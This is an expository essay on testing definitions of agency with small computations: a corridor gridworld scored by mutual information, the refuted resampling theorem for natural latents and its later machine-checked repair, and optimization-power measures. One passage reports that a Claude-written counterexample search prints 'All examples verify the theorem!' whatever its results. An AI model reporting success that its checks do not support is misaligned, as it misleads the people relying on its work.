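# Small computational experiments as checks on definitions of agency

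## What a small computation can show about a definition of agency

A definition of agency is a rule for deciding which systems act in pursuit of something, and to what degree. Almost every definition counts a chess player as an agent and excludes a falling stone, but theorists disagree about thermostats, bacteria and chess programs. Researchers in artificial intelligence, biology, physics and philosophy have written mathematical definitions of agency and of the related ideas of a goal, optimization, and the boundary between a system and its surroundings. Anybody can apply a mathematical definition to a fully specified system and calculate what it implies, which is a practical advantage over a verbal definition. Some theorists carry out numerical checks, which apply a definition in this way to a system small enough to inspect completely, such as a few squares of a grid or a handful of random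 variables.

### One definition in a corridor of three cells

Suppose we define agency as the degree to which what a system does depends on what it senses. This definition is too simple to be right, but it has the same form as more serious ones, and we can compute it in a very small world. A robot stands in the middle cell of a corridor three cells long. A charger stands in the left or right end cell, with equal probability, and the robot can detect which. The robot makes one move, left or right, and earns a reward of 1 if it lands on the charger and 0 otherwise.

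The corridor is a Markov decision process (MDP), which is a set of states and actions with transition probabilities and rewards. Its states are the six combinations of the robot's cell and the charger's side. An MDP laid out on a grid, like this one, is called a gridworld. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. "Always go left" and "flip a coin" are both policies.

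We can express "depends on" as a number using two ideas from information theory, entropy and mutual information. Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. To calculate it in bits, we multiply the probability p of each possible value by log₂(1/p) and add the results. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 80% of the time has 0.722 bits, and an outcome that is certain has 0 bits. The mutual information between two variables is how much knowing one lowers the entropy of the other, on average. The proposed score for agency is the mutual information between the charger's side and the robot's move.

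Suppose a robot moves toward the charger 80% of the time, whichever side the charger is on. Overall, half its moves are left and half are right, so each move has 1 bit of entropy. Knowing the charger's side reduces this to 0.722 bits. The score is the difference, 0.278 bits. The same calculation gives a score for any other policy.

| Policy | Score (bits) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always toward the charger | 1 | 1 |
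| Always away from the charger | 1 | 0 |
| Always left | 0 | 0.5 |
| Coin flip | 0 | 0.5 |
| Toward the charger 80% of the time, on either side | 0.278 | 0.8 |
| Left if the charger is on the left, coin flip if it is on the right | 0.311 | 0.75 |

The same corridor example can illustrate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average number of extra bits needed to record outcomes from a true distribution P when they are modelled with another distribution Q. Its formula is the sum of P(x) log₂[P(x)/Q(x)] over all values x. An observer who takes the 80% robot for a coin-flipper needs on average 0.278 extra bits to record each move. This equals the robot's score because mutual information is itself a KL divergence, the average number of extra bits needed when related variables are modelled as unrelated. Swapping the two distributions changes the divergence. Modelling a real coin-flipper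 as the 80% robot takes 0.322 extra bits per move, and an observer who is certain that the robot always finds the charger would need infinitely many bits to record its first miss.

Adding a lamp to the example illustrates conditional independence. The robot cannot see the charger and follows the lamp, which lights up on the charger's side four times out of five. The charger's side and the robot's move are still correlated. But once the lamp's side is known, the charger's side does not help predict the move, so the two are conditionally independent given the lamp. Several definitions of a system's boundary are based on this relation.

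### Three jobs for a check

A numerical check can look for a counterexample to a claimed theorem. Suppose someone conjectures that a robot with a higher score always earns at least as much as one with a lower score, reasoning that a robot can profit only from information that affects its moves. The table refutes this. The robot that always moves away from the charger scores 1 bit and earns nothing, while the robot that always goes left scores 0 and earns one half. One such case is enough, and people can accept it without agreeing on what an agent is. (A numerical counterexample also refuted a claimed theorem about natural latents, which are unobserved variables that make the parts of a system independent of one another and that can be determined from each part alone.) A search that finds no counterexample is much less conclusive, since it may have covered the wrong cases. A violation in the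 ninth decimal place may also be a rounding error.

Numerical checks can also compare a measure with intuition. The theorist lists systems whose status seems obvious, computes the measure for each and looks for wrong results. A goal-directedness measure has been tested this way on a mouse in a gridworld. The score in the corridor fails this kind of test. A weathervane's direction depends entirely on the wind's, so with two equally likely winds the weathervane scores 1 bit, as much as the best robot. The theorist can then change the measure or accept that weathervanes are minimal agents, and the calculation can't settle which is right. A less visible mistake is to choose cases so easy that any rival measure would pass. For example, the robot that always finds the charger and the robot that flips a coin make a poor test of the score, because average reward separates them too.

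Exploration is looser. The theorist runs a system to see what it does, without starting from a theorem or a list of verdicts. Cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update by the same local rule, are often used for this. In the best known, Conway's Game of Life, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One arrangement of five live cells, the R-pentomino, keeps the grid changing for 1,103 steps before it settles into still and repeating patterns, which would be hard to guess from the rule. Exploration fails if the run returns only what the programmer put in, but it can also fail by producing a surprise that nobody can explain. Bullock's *Levins and the Lure of Artificial Worlds* discusses the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg's observation that tinkering with a mechanism until it does something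 interesting is far easier than finding out why it does it.

Barandiaran and Moreno point out in *ALife Models as Epistemic Artefacts* that researchers can use the same artificial neural network to study dynamical systems in general, clarify the concept of learning, reproduce the behaviour of ants or model a particular circuit in a sea slug, and that each use has its own standard of success. They call models that formalize or compare definitions "conceptual models". The standard for these is how far the model's behaviour fits or conflicts with the relations that a theory asserts between its concepts. Most numerical checks on definitions of agency are conceptual models.

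### Consequences without new data

None of these jobs involves observing the world, so what can we learn from them? *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments* (Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock, 2000) offers an answer for artificial life, the field that studies life by building lifelike systems, mostly in software. It argues that a simulation is a thought experiment whose consequences follow from its premises, but not obviously. A simulation adds no data, because everything in it comes from its makers, including their tacit biases, but it can reveal what they had committed themselves to. The weathervane's perfect score followed from the proposed definition before anyone calculated it, but someone who liked the definition could easily have missed it.

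In Wheeler, Bullock and colleagues' *The View from Elsewhere*, the report of a workshop held in 2001, Wheeler objects to comparing simulations with thought experiments, because a thought experiment takes place in the imagination and a simulation does not. He would class simulations with the mathematical models of theoretical biology, except that simulations can drop some unrealistic assumptions (infinite populations, random mating) that modellers make only to keep the mathematics manageable. The classification matters little for checking a definition, since modellers also use mathematical models to work out the consequences of what somebody assumed.

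In the same report, the philosopher Mark Bedau remarks that purely verbal theories often sound plausible until someone tries to make them concrete enough to simulate. That is hard to dispute. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2021), in *The computational philosophy*, likewise argue that writing models in code teaches good habits of thought, and that simulations work better than thought experiments for some purposes. Bedau also makes a stronger claim, that the right simulation could settle an empirical question, such as whether evolution would produce similar creatures if life on Earth began again.

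Silverman and Bullock (2004), in *Empiricism in Artificial Life*, ask what would have to be true for that to work, and their answer depends on two senses of the word "artificial". Artificial light is real light that people make, while artificial lime flavouring only resembles lime, however closely. The distinction applies fairly well to toy systems. The corridor is a real MDP, so any claim about all MDPs that fails in the corridor is false. But the corridor only resembles the situation of an animal looking for food, so biologists can't learn anything about the animal from a result in it until somebody has argued for the likeness.

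A small computation is also easier to follow. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose work Beisbart (2021) discusses, argued that computer simulations are opaque roughly because nobody can know all the computational steps between input and output. In a three-cell corridor anybody can know them, so a person can work out by hand why a surprising number came out. Bullock describes a case in which a small computation led to mathematics in this way. In 1973, John Maynard Smith and George Price published the first model of an evolutionarily stable strategy (a behaviour that, once common, no rare alternative can displace) and solved it with a simple computer model. Within a year Maynard Smith could treat similar models analytically, and he seldom published computational ones afterwards.

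### What a counterexample does to a definition

In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos (1963) classifies the ways people respond to a counterexample. His example is Euler's formula, by which the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2 for any solid with flat faces. A cube satisfies the formula (8 − 12 + 6 = 2), but a cube with a smaller cubical hollow inside it does not (16 − 24 + 12 = 4). In monster-barring, the defender redefines "polyhedron" to exclude the hollow cube. In exception-barring, the defender keeps the definition but restricts the formula to a domain that looks safe, such as solids without hollows or dents. Lemma-incorporation takes more work, because the defender has to find the step in the proof that the counterexample violates and add it to the theorem as a condition. The proof of Euler's formula begins by removing one face and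 stretching the rest of the surface flat, which is impossible with the hollow cube. The improved theorem therefore covers the solids for which the stretching works, a class that no one had a reason to define before the proof failed for the hollow cube.

We could defend the failed conjecture about robots and rewards in the same ways. We could say that a robot which runs from its charger is not a proper robot, but that would save the conjecture without teaching us anything. We could also restrict the conjecture to robots that move toward the charger at least half the time on each side, but it would still be false. Varying the two probabilities from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1 gives 36 such robots, and the two in the last two rows of the table are a counterexample. The lopsided robot, which always goes left when the charger is on the left and picks a direction at random when it is on the right,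 scores 0.311 bits and earns 0.75. The evenly reliable robot scores lower, at 0.278 bits, but earns more, at 0.8.

The lopsided robot moves right only when the charger is on the right, so a quarter of the time its move identifies the charger's side with certainty, which adds a lot of information to its score. The original argument implicitly assumed that equal amounts of information bring equal rewards. This assumption holds among robots that are equally reliable on both sides and right at least half the time. For them, score and reward rise together, and the conjecture becomes a theorem. Another theorem holds for all the robots, with no restriction: any robot that earns more than one half on average must have a positive score. This is because a robot with a score of zero moves left with the same probability wherever the charger is, so it earns exactly one half on average.

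Lakatos's scheme fits counterexample searches better than it fits comparisons with intuition. Anyone can count the corners of a hollow cube, but it is much less clear whether a weathervane refutes a definition of agency or only stretches the word "agent". Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* has a section on refutations that work by stretching a concept. Not all conceptual work in mathematics follows the scheme, either. The blog post *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) credits Lakatos with showing the importance of dialogue but denies that his method describes recent discussions of how to generalize the idea of a smooth space.

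### The theorist's thumb on the scale

Silverman and Bullock retell a story from a 1997 book by the complexity scientist John Casti. After an underdog won the Super Bowl, Casti wondered whether the team had been lucky. He replayed the match many times in a football computer game, and because the underdog won more often than it lost, he concluded that the win was not luck. Silverman and Bullock reply that the programmers may have known the result and adjusted the game to match it, or let other results influence them without noticing. If so, Casti had learned only about the programmers' opinions.

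A theorist who tests a definition of agency is open to the same suspicion, and in one respect more so, because the same person often picks the system, the measure and the intuition that the measure has to match. In *The View from Elsewhere*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth repeats a warning from the ecologist Volker Grimm about models with many free parameters: "what-you-want-is-what-you-get". A toy system has few parameters, but someone still chose them. The natural way to program the robot in the corridor is with a single reliability setting for both sides. The false conjecture about robots that favour the charger then comes out true at every value of that setting, to any number of decimal places, so the theorist could publish a confirmation without having cheated.

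Silverman and Bullock quote the philosopher Alan Chalmers, who grants that theory informs every experiment but holds that the world determines the result, so experimenters cannot make outcomes conform to their theories. Silverman and Bullock doubt that this is true of a computer program, but it is true of one part of a numerical check. The author is free to choose the system and the measure, but once these are specified, the author cannot influence the result, and a critic can recompute it.

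How much the choice of system matters depends on what the computation is used for. Bullock contrasts two questions about a rug. Whether it fits the floor of a room is a matter of undisputed geometry, and a program can simply calculate the answer. Whether it suits the room is a matter of taste, for which there is no agreed theory, so a program can at most help people see what their own ideas about taste imply. Checking a counterexample to a theorem is like answering the first question, because the counterexample holds no matter who chose the system or why. Checking whether a measure matches its author's intuitions is closer to answering the second, and there the motive for choosing the system matters a great deal.

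### Three questions for every case

A computation tests a theory only if it has a possible outcome, specified in advance if possible, that the theorist would have to count as a failure. The experiment with the 36 robots had such an outcome, and the result went against the theory. The robot that always finds the charger could not have produced one, because any measure of dependence gives it the top score.

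An author's own example is the weakest test of a definition, particularly if the author developed the definition from it. A system is harder to tailor to the desired result if a critic proposed it or other researchers built it earlier for a different purpose. An exhaustive search also makes tailoring harder because the author can't select only favourable cases, although someone still has to decide what to search.

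One way to judge a small computation is to check whether it changed the theory. A theorem may gain a condition, a measure may lose a term, or an author may give up an intuition. The computation can also be useful if the theory stays the same, because a definition that survives a search that could have refuted it deserves some trust. If the check could not have failed, its result only illustrates the definition.

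## Natural latents: a theorem broken by a numerical counterexample

An agent that pursues a goal needs a model of the world that includes whatever the goal refers to. To keep a room warm, for example, an agent has to infer the temperature from raw sensor readings. The temperature is then a latent, a variable that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different minds in the same environment would settle on roughly the same latents. In 2021 he tested it on simulated networks of random variables, looking for short summaries that captured all the information in one part of a network about distant parts. He and his colleague David Lorell later developed a more general theory. *Natural Latents: The Math* presents it as a way to condense the earlier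 results and to handle approximation, which those results did not. In 2025 the two published a theorem from this theory, along with a numerical check that seemed to support it, but other people's numerical checks showed that the theorem was false.

### A coin tossed in two batches

Take a coin whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with no value more likely than another. Somebody tosses it a thousand times and then a thousand times more. Let X₁ be the results of the first batch, X₂ the results of the second, and Λ (capital lambda) the coin's bias. The batches are correlated, since 700 heads in the first make about 700 likely in the second. But they are conditionally independent given the bias. This is mediation, and in symbols it is

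I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0,

where I(A; B | C) is the average information that A gives about B to someone who knows C.

The other requirement is redundancy. Each batch alone should give nearly all the information about Λ that the two give together:

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≈ 0 and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≈ 0.

The first thousand tosses give about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, and the second thousand add only about half a bit. A latent is a natural latent with error ε if all three quantities are at most some small number ε, so the bias of this coin is a natural latent with an error of about half a bit. Each quantity is also the KL divergence between the true distribution and the closest distribution that meets the corresponding condition exactly.

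Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies these conditions a stochastic natural latent. A deterministic natural latent must satisfy mediation and a stricter form of redundancy, H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε, where H(A | B) is the entropy left in A once B is known. Each batch must then reveal Λ itself, not just what the other batch could reveal about it. The bias falls far short of this stricter condition. Written to 20 binary digits, it has 20 bits of entropy, and the first batch removes only 4.4 of them because the tosses reveal almost nothing about the later digits.

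If we drop the noisy digits and keep only the first, which records whether the coin favours heads, either batch determines it to within about 0.04 bits. But this digit mediates poorly, because the batches still share about 2.9 bits of information once it is known. Keeping more digits lowers the mediation error but raises the two errors in recovering the digits from each batch.

Wentworth and Lorell wanted deterministic latents because they allow translation between models. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) shows that such a latent is unique up to relabelling, apart from small errors. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) shows that if Alice's latent is a deterministic natural latent, it is a function of any mediating latent Bob uses. For stochastic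 natural latents, an earlier paper by Wentworth, also called *Natural Latents*, establishes only that Alice's latent is a stochastic function of Bob's, which means that Bob's latent determines the probabilities of Alice's but not its value.

Stochastic natural latents are more general than deterministic ones and easier to look for in data. A researcher can search for three variables, each of which makes the other two independent. If every stochastic natural latent came with a deterministic one that was nearly as good, researchers could search for stochastic latents and then use the deterministic ones in their reasoning.

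When the errors are exactly zero, this is easy to prove. The joint probabilities of X₁ and X₂ can be written as a table. An exact natural latent can exist only if the nonzero entries fall into separate blocks that share no row or column, and if X₁ and X₂ are independent within each block. The block's label is then a deterministic natural latent. A stochastic one can be the same label with random noise attached, and removing the noise keeps the errors at zero. With small errors, the blocks are no longer clearly separated, as in the coin example, and there may be no obvious label. On 21 April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that the implication still holds approximately, so that a stochastic natural latent with error ε guarantees a deterministic one with an error of perhaps 2ε or 3ε.

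### The resampling theorem

Four months later they closed the bounty with their own proof, published as *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025). They expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on it. The proof turned a stochastic latent into a deterministic one in stages. One stage modified the latent until no condition could improve without another getting worse, then merged any of its values that implied the same probabilities for the observations. This worked only if the latent already satisfied one redundancy condition perfectly, which they relied on a theorem from Wentworth and Lorell's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025) to ensure.

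Resampling replaces Λ with Λ′, drawn from the distribution of Λ given X₂ alone. Because the draw depends only on X₂, I(Λ′; X₁ | X₂) = 0. The theorem concerned the other redundancy error, I(Λ′; X₂ | X₁), which was supposed to be at most 9ε if both redundancy errors of Λ were at most ε. This is plausible because a latent that is almost redundant should contain almost nothing that X₂ cannot supply.

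The proof had three steps. Wentworth and Lorell first replaced Λ with a variable that equals Λ with some small probability and is otherwise blank. This shrinks all the errors by the same factor, so any violation of the theorem could be turned into one with tiny errors, and they only had to rule those out. They then used a second-order Taylor expansion, in which the KL divergence between two nearly equal distributions P and Q is about twice the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all outcomes. The divergence is then approximately the square of an ordinary distance, which obeys the triangle inequality. Finally, they connected the two distributions by a path of three segments, each at most √ε long in suitable units. The path was therefore at most 3√ε long, and squaring that gives 9ε.

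They also searched numerically for the worst case, varying the distribution of X₁, X₂ and Λ to make the resampled error as large as possible for a given sum of the two original errors. The largest ratio they could read off the plot was about 4. Since the sum is at most 2ε, the resampled error would be at most about 8ε, just under the limit they had proved. In the worst cases one of the original errors was much larger than the other, so they expected the true limit to be nearer 4ε. In another search they added the mediation error to the sum, and the ratio was roughly 1.

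### A fault and an alarm

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to attempt the bounty. When it closed, they decided to study the proof and improve its factor. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), they recall spending about 20 hours on the proof before they found a fatal flaw. In October 2025 they posted a counterexample in which the resampled error was more than ten times the larger of the two original errors. With Lorell's help, they soon had examples in which the ratio was as large as they liked.

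A simpler system shows how this can happen. Suppose a machine develops a fault with a very small probability m. An alarm rings with probability 1/2 if there is a fault and never rings otherwise. X₁ records whether the alarm rings, X₂ records whether there is a fault, and the latent Λ is a copy of X₁.

Anyone who knows whether the alarm rang knows Λ, so I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) = 0. Someone who knows only whether there is a fault has exactly 1 bit of uncertainty about Λ if there is one and none if there isn't, so I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) = m bits. Both errors are tiny. Resampling replaces Λ with Λ′, which is the result of a fresh coin toss if there is a fault and 0 if there isn't.

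An observer who hears no alarm assigns a fault a probability of about m/2. If the observer then learns that Λ′ = 1, a fault becomes certain, a gain of about log₂(2/m) bits, which grows without limit as m shrinks. This happens with a probability of only m/4, but the original error was also only m. For small m, the ratio of the resampled error to the original is about 0.36 + 0.25 log₂(1/m).

| Probability of a fault | Original error (bits) | Resampled error (bits) | Ratio |
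|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 2.0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.3 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 1.03 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10.3 |
| 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻²⁴ | 2.03 × 10⁻²³ | 20.3 |

The theorem required every combination of values to have a positive probability. Some combinations here have zero probability, but giving them a tiny one barely changes the figures. The copy also mediates perfectly between fault and alarm, so adding the mediation error to the original errors does not rescue the theorem. The example does not count against the larger conjecture, because the copy of the alarm is already a deterministic natural latent with a total error of m, and only the attempt to improve it by resampling makes it worse.

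### Probabilities that shrink together

The mistake was in the Taylor expansion. Suppose one of two possible outcomes has probability z under P and z/100 under Q. When z is small, the KL divergence from P to Q is about 3.6z nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but the second-order formula gives about 1.6z. Making z smaller brings the two distributions closer together in the ordinary sense, but the approximation remains too low by a factor of 2.2. If Q gives the first outcome a probability of z/1,000,000 instead, the factor is about 6.4.

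The expansion is accurate when the ratio of Q to P is close to 1 for every outcome that matters, and a small difference between them is not enough. The first step of the proof shrank the probabilities and their differences by the same factor, so it did not change the ratios. When Gillen pointed this out in the comments, the initial reply was that the third-order term carries a factor of P and so still goes to zero. That is true, but the second-order term goes to zero just as fast, so the relative error stays the same. Wentworth and Lorell accepted the point after working through the code and the mathematics, and later estimated a more than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

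Wentworth and Lorell had already found counterexamples in which nearly all the probability fell on one outcome, but had taken them for numerical error. Gillen and Harwood at first thought the same of theirs, and one of them spent a full day looking for a bug in his code. They kept going because they wanted numerical support for a tighter bound before they tried to prove one.

The suspicion was reasonable because standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, and one of the strengthened counterexamples contains probabilities of 10⁻⁹⁰ and 10⁻⁹¹. Adding 10⁻⁹¹ to 0.25 in this arithmetic gives exactly 0.25. Gillen and Harwood settled the question with SymPy, which manipulates formulas symbolically and can evaluate them to as many digits as the user asks for, and the violation remained. But SymPy sometimes dropped precision without warning, and they eventually switched to Mathematica.

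The published search for the worst case was therefore much weaker evidence than it seemed. In the alarm example, the ratio passes 9 only when faults are rarer than about four in a hundred billion. A search that starts from ordinary-looking distributions is unlikely to reach faults that rare, and if it does, its output looks like a rounding error. The proved factor of 9 and the observed factor of 8 were close by coincidence, but their closeness made both numbers more believable.

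### Changing the claim or changing the measure

There were two kinds of attempted repair to the failed theorem. One was to look for a weaker statement that was true and still useful. The candidate, chainability, relies on the fact that we can make a distribution satisfy a condition exactly by rebuilding it. For example, to impose one redundancy condition on the distribution P, we keep the probabilities of X₁ and X₂ and redraw Λ from X₁ alone. To impose the other, we redraw Λ from X₂ alone. The conjecture was that if we impose two conditions in succession, the KL divergence between P and the resulting distribution is at most a fixed multiple of the sum of the errors from imposing each condition separately. A quick numerical test suggested that for one redundancy condition and mediation the multiple was 1.

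This time the numerical search came before any proof. Lorell tested the most general form of the conjecture, for arbitrary patterns of dependence among variables, and found it was false. The pair obtained a proof for the two redundancy conditions alone after some discussion with a language model. Let S be the distribution after redrawing Λ from X₂, and R the distribution after redrawing it from X₁ and then from X₂. The divergence from P to R is exactly the divergence from P to S plus the divergence from S to R. The divergence from S to R cannot exceed the error from redrawing Λ from X₁ alone, since redrawing from X₂ only averages the differences that the first redraw introduced. The total is therefore at most the sum of the two separate errors.

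Chainability can be true while the resampling theorem is false because their errors are averages over different distributions. In chainability, every term except an intermediate one is an average under the original distribution P. In the resampling theorem, the original errors are averages under P, but the final error is an average under the resampled distribution, which may give some outcomes far more weight than P does. In the alarm example, a silent alarm with a latent value of 1 has probability 0 under P and m/4 after resampling.

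The other repair was to measure errors with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Lorell (2025) proved a version of the original theorem for this measure on 31 October, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between P and Q is the average of the KL divergences from P and from Q to their equal mixture. Since the mixture gives every outcome at least half the probability that either distribution gives it, neither KL divergence can exceed 1 bit. The measure is symmetric, and its square root satisfies the triangle inequality, so Lorell could reason about distances without a Taylor expansion.

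The new theorem also covers mediation. If we redraw the latent from X₁ alone, one redundancy error becomes zero and the other is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)², where ε₁ and ε₂ are the original redundancy errors. The new mediation error is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε_med)². Each new error is therefore at most five times the sum of the three original errors. In the alarm example, where we redraw from X₂, the error in this measure after redrawing is about 0.9 times the original error, however rare the fault is.

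Lorell then tested the bounds on three binary variables, using random distributions and an optimizer that searched for violations, and every check passed. A commenter had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a separate search for counterexamples, and warned that he had not read the code. It also found none. Its first program tests several examples and then prints "Summary: All examples verify the theorem!" regardless of the results, although the individual results printed above it can show a failure. Neither check adds much to a proof that a reader can follow line by line in an afternoon.

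Lorell left open whether the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the right measure. One commenter argued against wanting the KL divergence to be symmetric, because the true distribution and the model of it have different roles. Another replied that a theory of useful concepts should measure exactly the KL divergence, since a mind that chooses variables for prediction wants to keep it low.

The KL divergence had already caused trouble in an earlier result. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) refuted a theorem that its authors had hoped to prove. The counterexample uses two strings of a million random bits each. One agent is almost sure that the second string copies the first, and another is almost sure that the two are independent, but each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. Their beliefs are therefore only about 50 bits apart in KL divergence. For the first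 agent, the string itself is a natural latent with an error of about a billionth of a bit. For the second, a latent that carries no information is equally good. The two latents differ by a million bits, so agents whose predictions are close in KL divergence are not guaranteed to have similar latents. The authors considered changing the measure of error then too, but they hoped to connect the theory to thermodynamics, where the KL divergence is standard.

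### When copying beats ignoring

None of this decided whether the original conjecture was true. The conjecture is harder to refute than the resampling theorem, which was about one particular replacement latent and so could be refuted by a single calculation. The conjecture asserts only that some good deterministic latent exists, so a critic would have to rule out every candidate. One commenter on the bounty offered a system of three related bits in which seven candidate latents all had errors more than five times that of the stochastic one. An eighth candidate, the logical AND of the two observed bits, later turned out to have an error only about 2.5 times that of the stochastic latent.

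Gillen and Harwood computed the best latents for the smallest interesting case, in which X is a fair coin toss and Y is a copy of X that is wrong with probability q. Two deterministic latents are always available. One is a copy of X. It mediates perfectly, and its only error is H(X | Y). The other is a constant, which can be determined from either variable, so its only error is the mutual information I(X; Y). The copy is better when q is small, and the constant is better when X and Y are nearly independent. At q ≈ 0.11, both have the same total error, about half a bit.

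Gillen and Harwood's optimizer found no deterministic latent better than these two in this family. Stochastic latents do better near the switch. When X and Y agree, the best one found at q ≈ 0.11 equals their common value about 95% of the time. When they disagree, it takes a random value. Its total error is about 0.275 bits. The best deterministic latent's error is about 1.82 times as large, which was the largest ratio in the family. Gillen and Harwood derived a formula for the best stochastic latent they found and showed that any small change makes it worse, but they did not rule out that a larger change could improve it.

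For other distributions they had to rely on searches. With two values per variable, they found no ratio above 1.82. With three values, the largest ratios clustered around 1.79, apart from a few higher ones that they traced to the optimizer getting stuck. When the optimizer misses the best deterministic latent, the ratio comes out too high, and somebody will probably investigate. But nobody notices when the ratio comes out too low because the optimizer missed the best stochastic latent.

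A general proof would need a richer set of deterministic latents than copies of X or Y and a constant. A commenter pointed out that if X and Y are strings of 2k random bits that agree in the first k places and are otherwise independent, the shared half is a natural latent with zero error, while a copy of X or Y, or a constant, has an error of k bits. In January 2026 Gillen and Harwood still thought the conjecture was true but had no good leads on a proof. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might find one within a year or two.

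### A machine-checked proof

Seven months later, on 11 August 2026, Lorell announced a proof that he had produced over about a month by working with large language models. The page with the failed proof now has a note about the new one. The new proof is written in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. Lorell proved that for any two variables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic function of the two whose errors add up to at most C times the summed errors of any stochastic latent, where the constant C does not depend on the distribution. His value for C was 1771.

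Lorell found the proof too convoluted to want to write it out in prose, so people have to trust it on different grounds from the August 2025 proof. That proof was readable, but its first readers congratulated the authors without noticing the flaw. The main risk with a Lean proof is that the formal statement differs from the intended one. Before Lorell's announcement, one commenter had written his own formal version of the conjecture without AI. He reported that Lorell's proof, with a little connecting code, establishes that version too. He also ran the proof through a stricter checker. These checks are good evidence that the theorem is true, but they don't explain why it is true.

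A factor of 1771 is far larger than the bounty's target of 2 or 3, and people began to reduce it almost at once. In the discussion of the announcement, one participant reported that Anthropic's model Fable had reduced it to 698, and a later comment gave 96, the lowest value reported there. Another commenter described a Lean proof, made mostly with OpenAI's GPT 5.6, of a bound for more than two variables. This bound gets looser as the number of variables grows.

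Lorell expected the true constant to be much smaller. In his numerical tests, 1.838 had kept appearing, which was close to what Gillen and Harwood had found. But a commenter reported, with code, that the constant must be at least 1.948. If that is right, the numerical evidence had again underestimated the worst case, because some distributions are worse than any that either group's searches had found. The error is far smaller than with resampling, where there was no worst case to find, and it does not affect the theorem.

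Another participant in the discussion wanted a stronger theorem. Lorell's result adds the errors together, so a deterministic latent can make up for poor mediation with good redundancy. The proposed version would prevent this by requiring the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, and would bound its redundancy errors by a multiple of the stochastic latent's. A commenter posted a counterexample, found by the AI model Claude Opus 5, that is small enough to check by hand.

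Let X again be a fair coin toss and Y a copy that is wrong with probability 0.1. X and Y share 0.531 bits, and someone who knows Y lacks 0.469 bits about X. The stochastic latent independently reveals X with probability 0.1 and is otherwise blank. When the latent is blank, X and Y still share all 0.531 bits, so its mediation error is 0.9 × 0.531 = 0.478 bits. Its redundancy errors are 0 for someone who knows X and 0.1 × 0.469 = 0.047 bits for someone who knows Y.

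A deterministic latent must now have a mediation error of at most 0.478 bits, which excludes the constant, whose error is 0.531 bits. Any other function of X and Y must give different values to at least two pairs of combinations that differ in only one variable, and each such pair adds half of 0.469 bits to the redundancy errors. Their total is therefore at least 0.469 bits, which copying X achieves. This is ten times the stochastic latent's 0.047 bits. If the latent revealed X with probability 0.01 instead, the ratio would be 100, so no fixed multiple is large enough. The example is consistent with Lorell's theorem, which adds all three errors together, because the total error is 0.525 bits for the stochastic latent and only 0.469 bits for the copy of X.

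The constant latent misses the limit by just 0.053 bits. If the stronger version allowed a fixed amount of slack, the constant would qualify whenever the latent revealed X rarely enough, and the ratio in this example could no longer grow without bound. The commenter who had proposed the stronger version agreed it was false and began work on a weaker one.

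## Optimization power: counting improbable outcomes in toy systems

Natural latents concern what an agent's model of the world might contain. A definition of agency also has to cover what the agent does to the world. Many theorists start with optimization, which roughly means moving a system toward states that rank high by some standard. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure of optimization in 2008, and Alex Flint proposed a different kind of definition in 2020. People have discussed both at length using examples such as bottle caps and balls in valleys, but they have seldom calculated anything. Several claims in this literature turn out to be wrong when we do the arithmetic.

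### Improbable outcomes and wide basins

The measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is based on how hard it would be to do as well by chance. The optimization power of an outcome x, in bits, is

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x).

The probability comes from a baseline distribution, which describes what would happen without an optimizer. Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) illustrates the measure with three coin tosses, where more heads are better. Three heads score 3 bits, two heads score 1 bit, one head scores 0.19 bits, and no heads score 0. The calculation requires a baseline and a preference ordering, which ranks the outcomes without measuring how much better one is than another, but it doesn't require any information about how the outcome came about.

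Yudkowsky treats a high score as strong evidence that an optimizer was present. A commenter objected that this repeats a common mistake about statistical significance. If every optimizer that could be present would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would produce an outcome that good only once in 1,024 tries.

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite perturbations along the way. To apply the definition, we have to specify the possible configurations, the target set, the basin and the perturbations. We also need some way to compare the sizes of the target and the basin, but not a baseline distribution. A ball in a valley is an optimizing system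 because it rolls back to the bottom after a push. Billiard balls bouncing around a table are not, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

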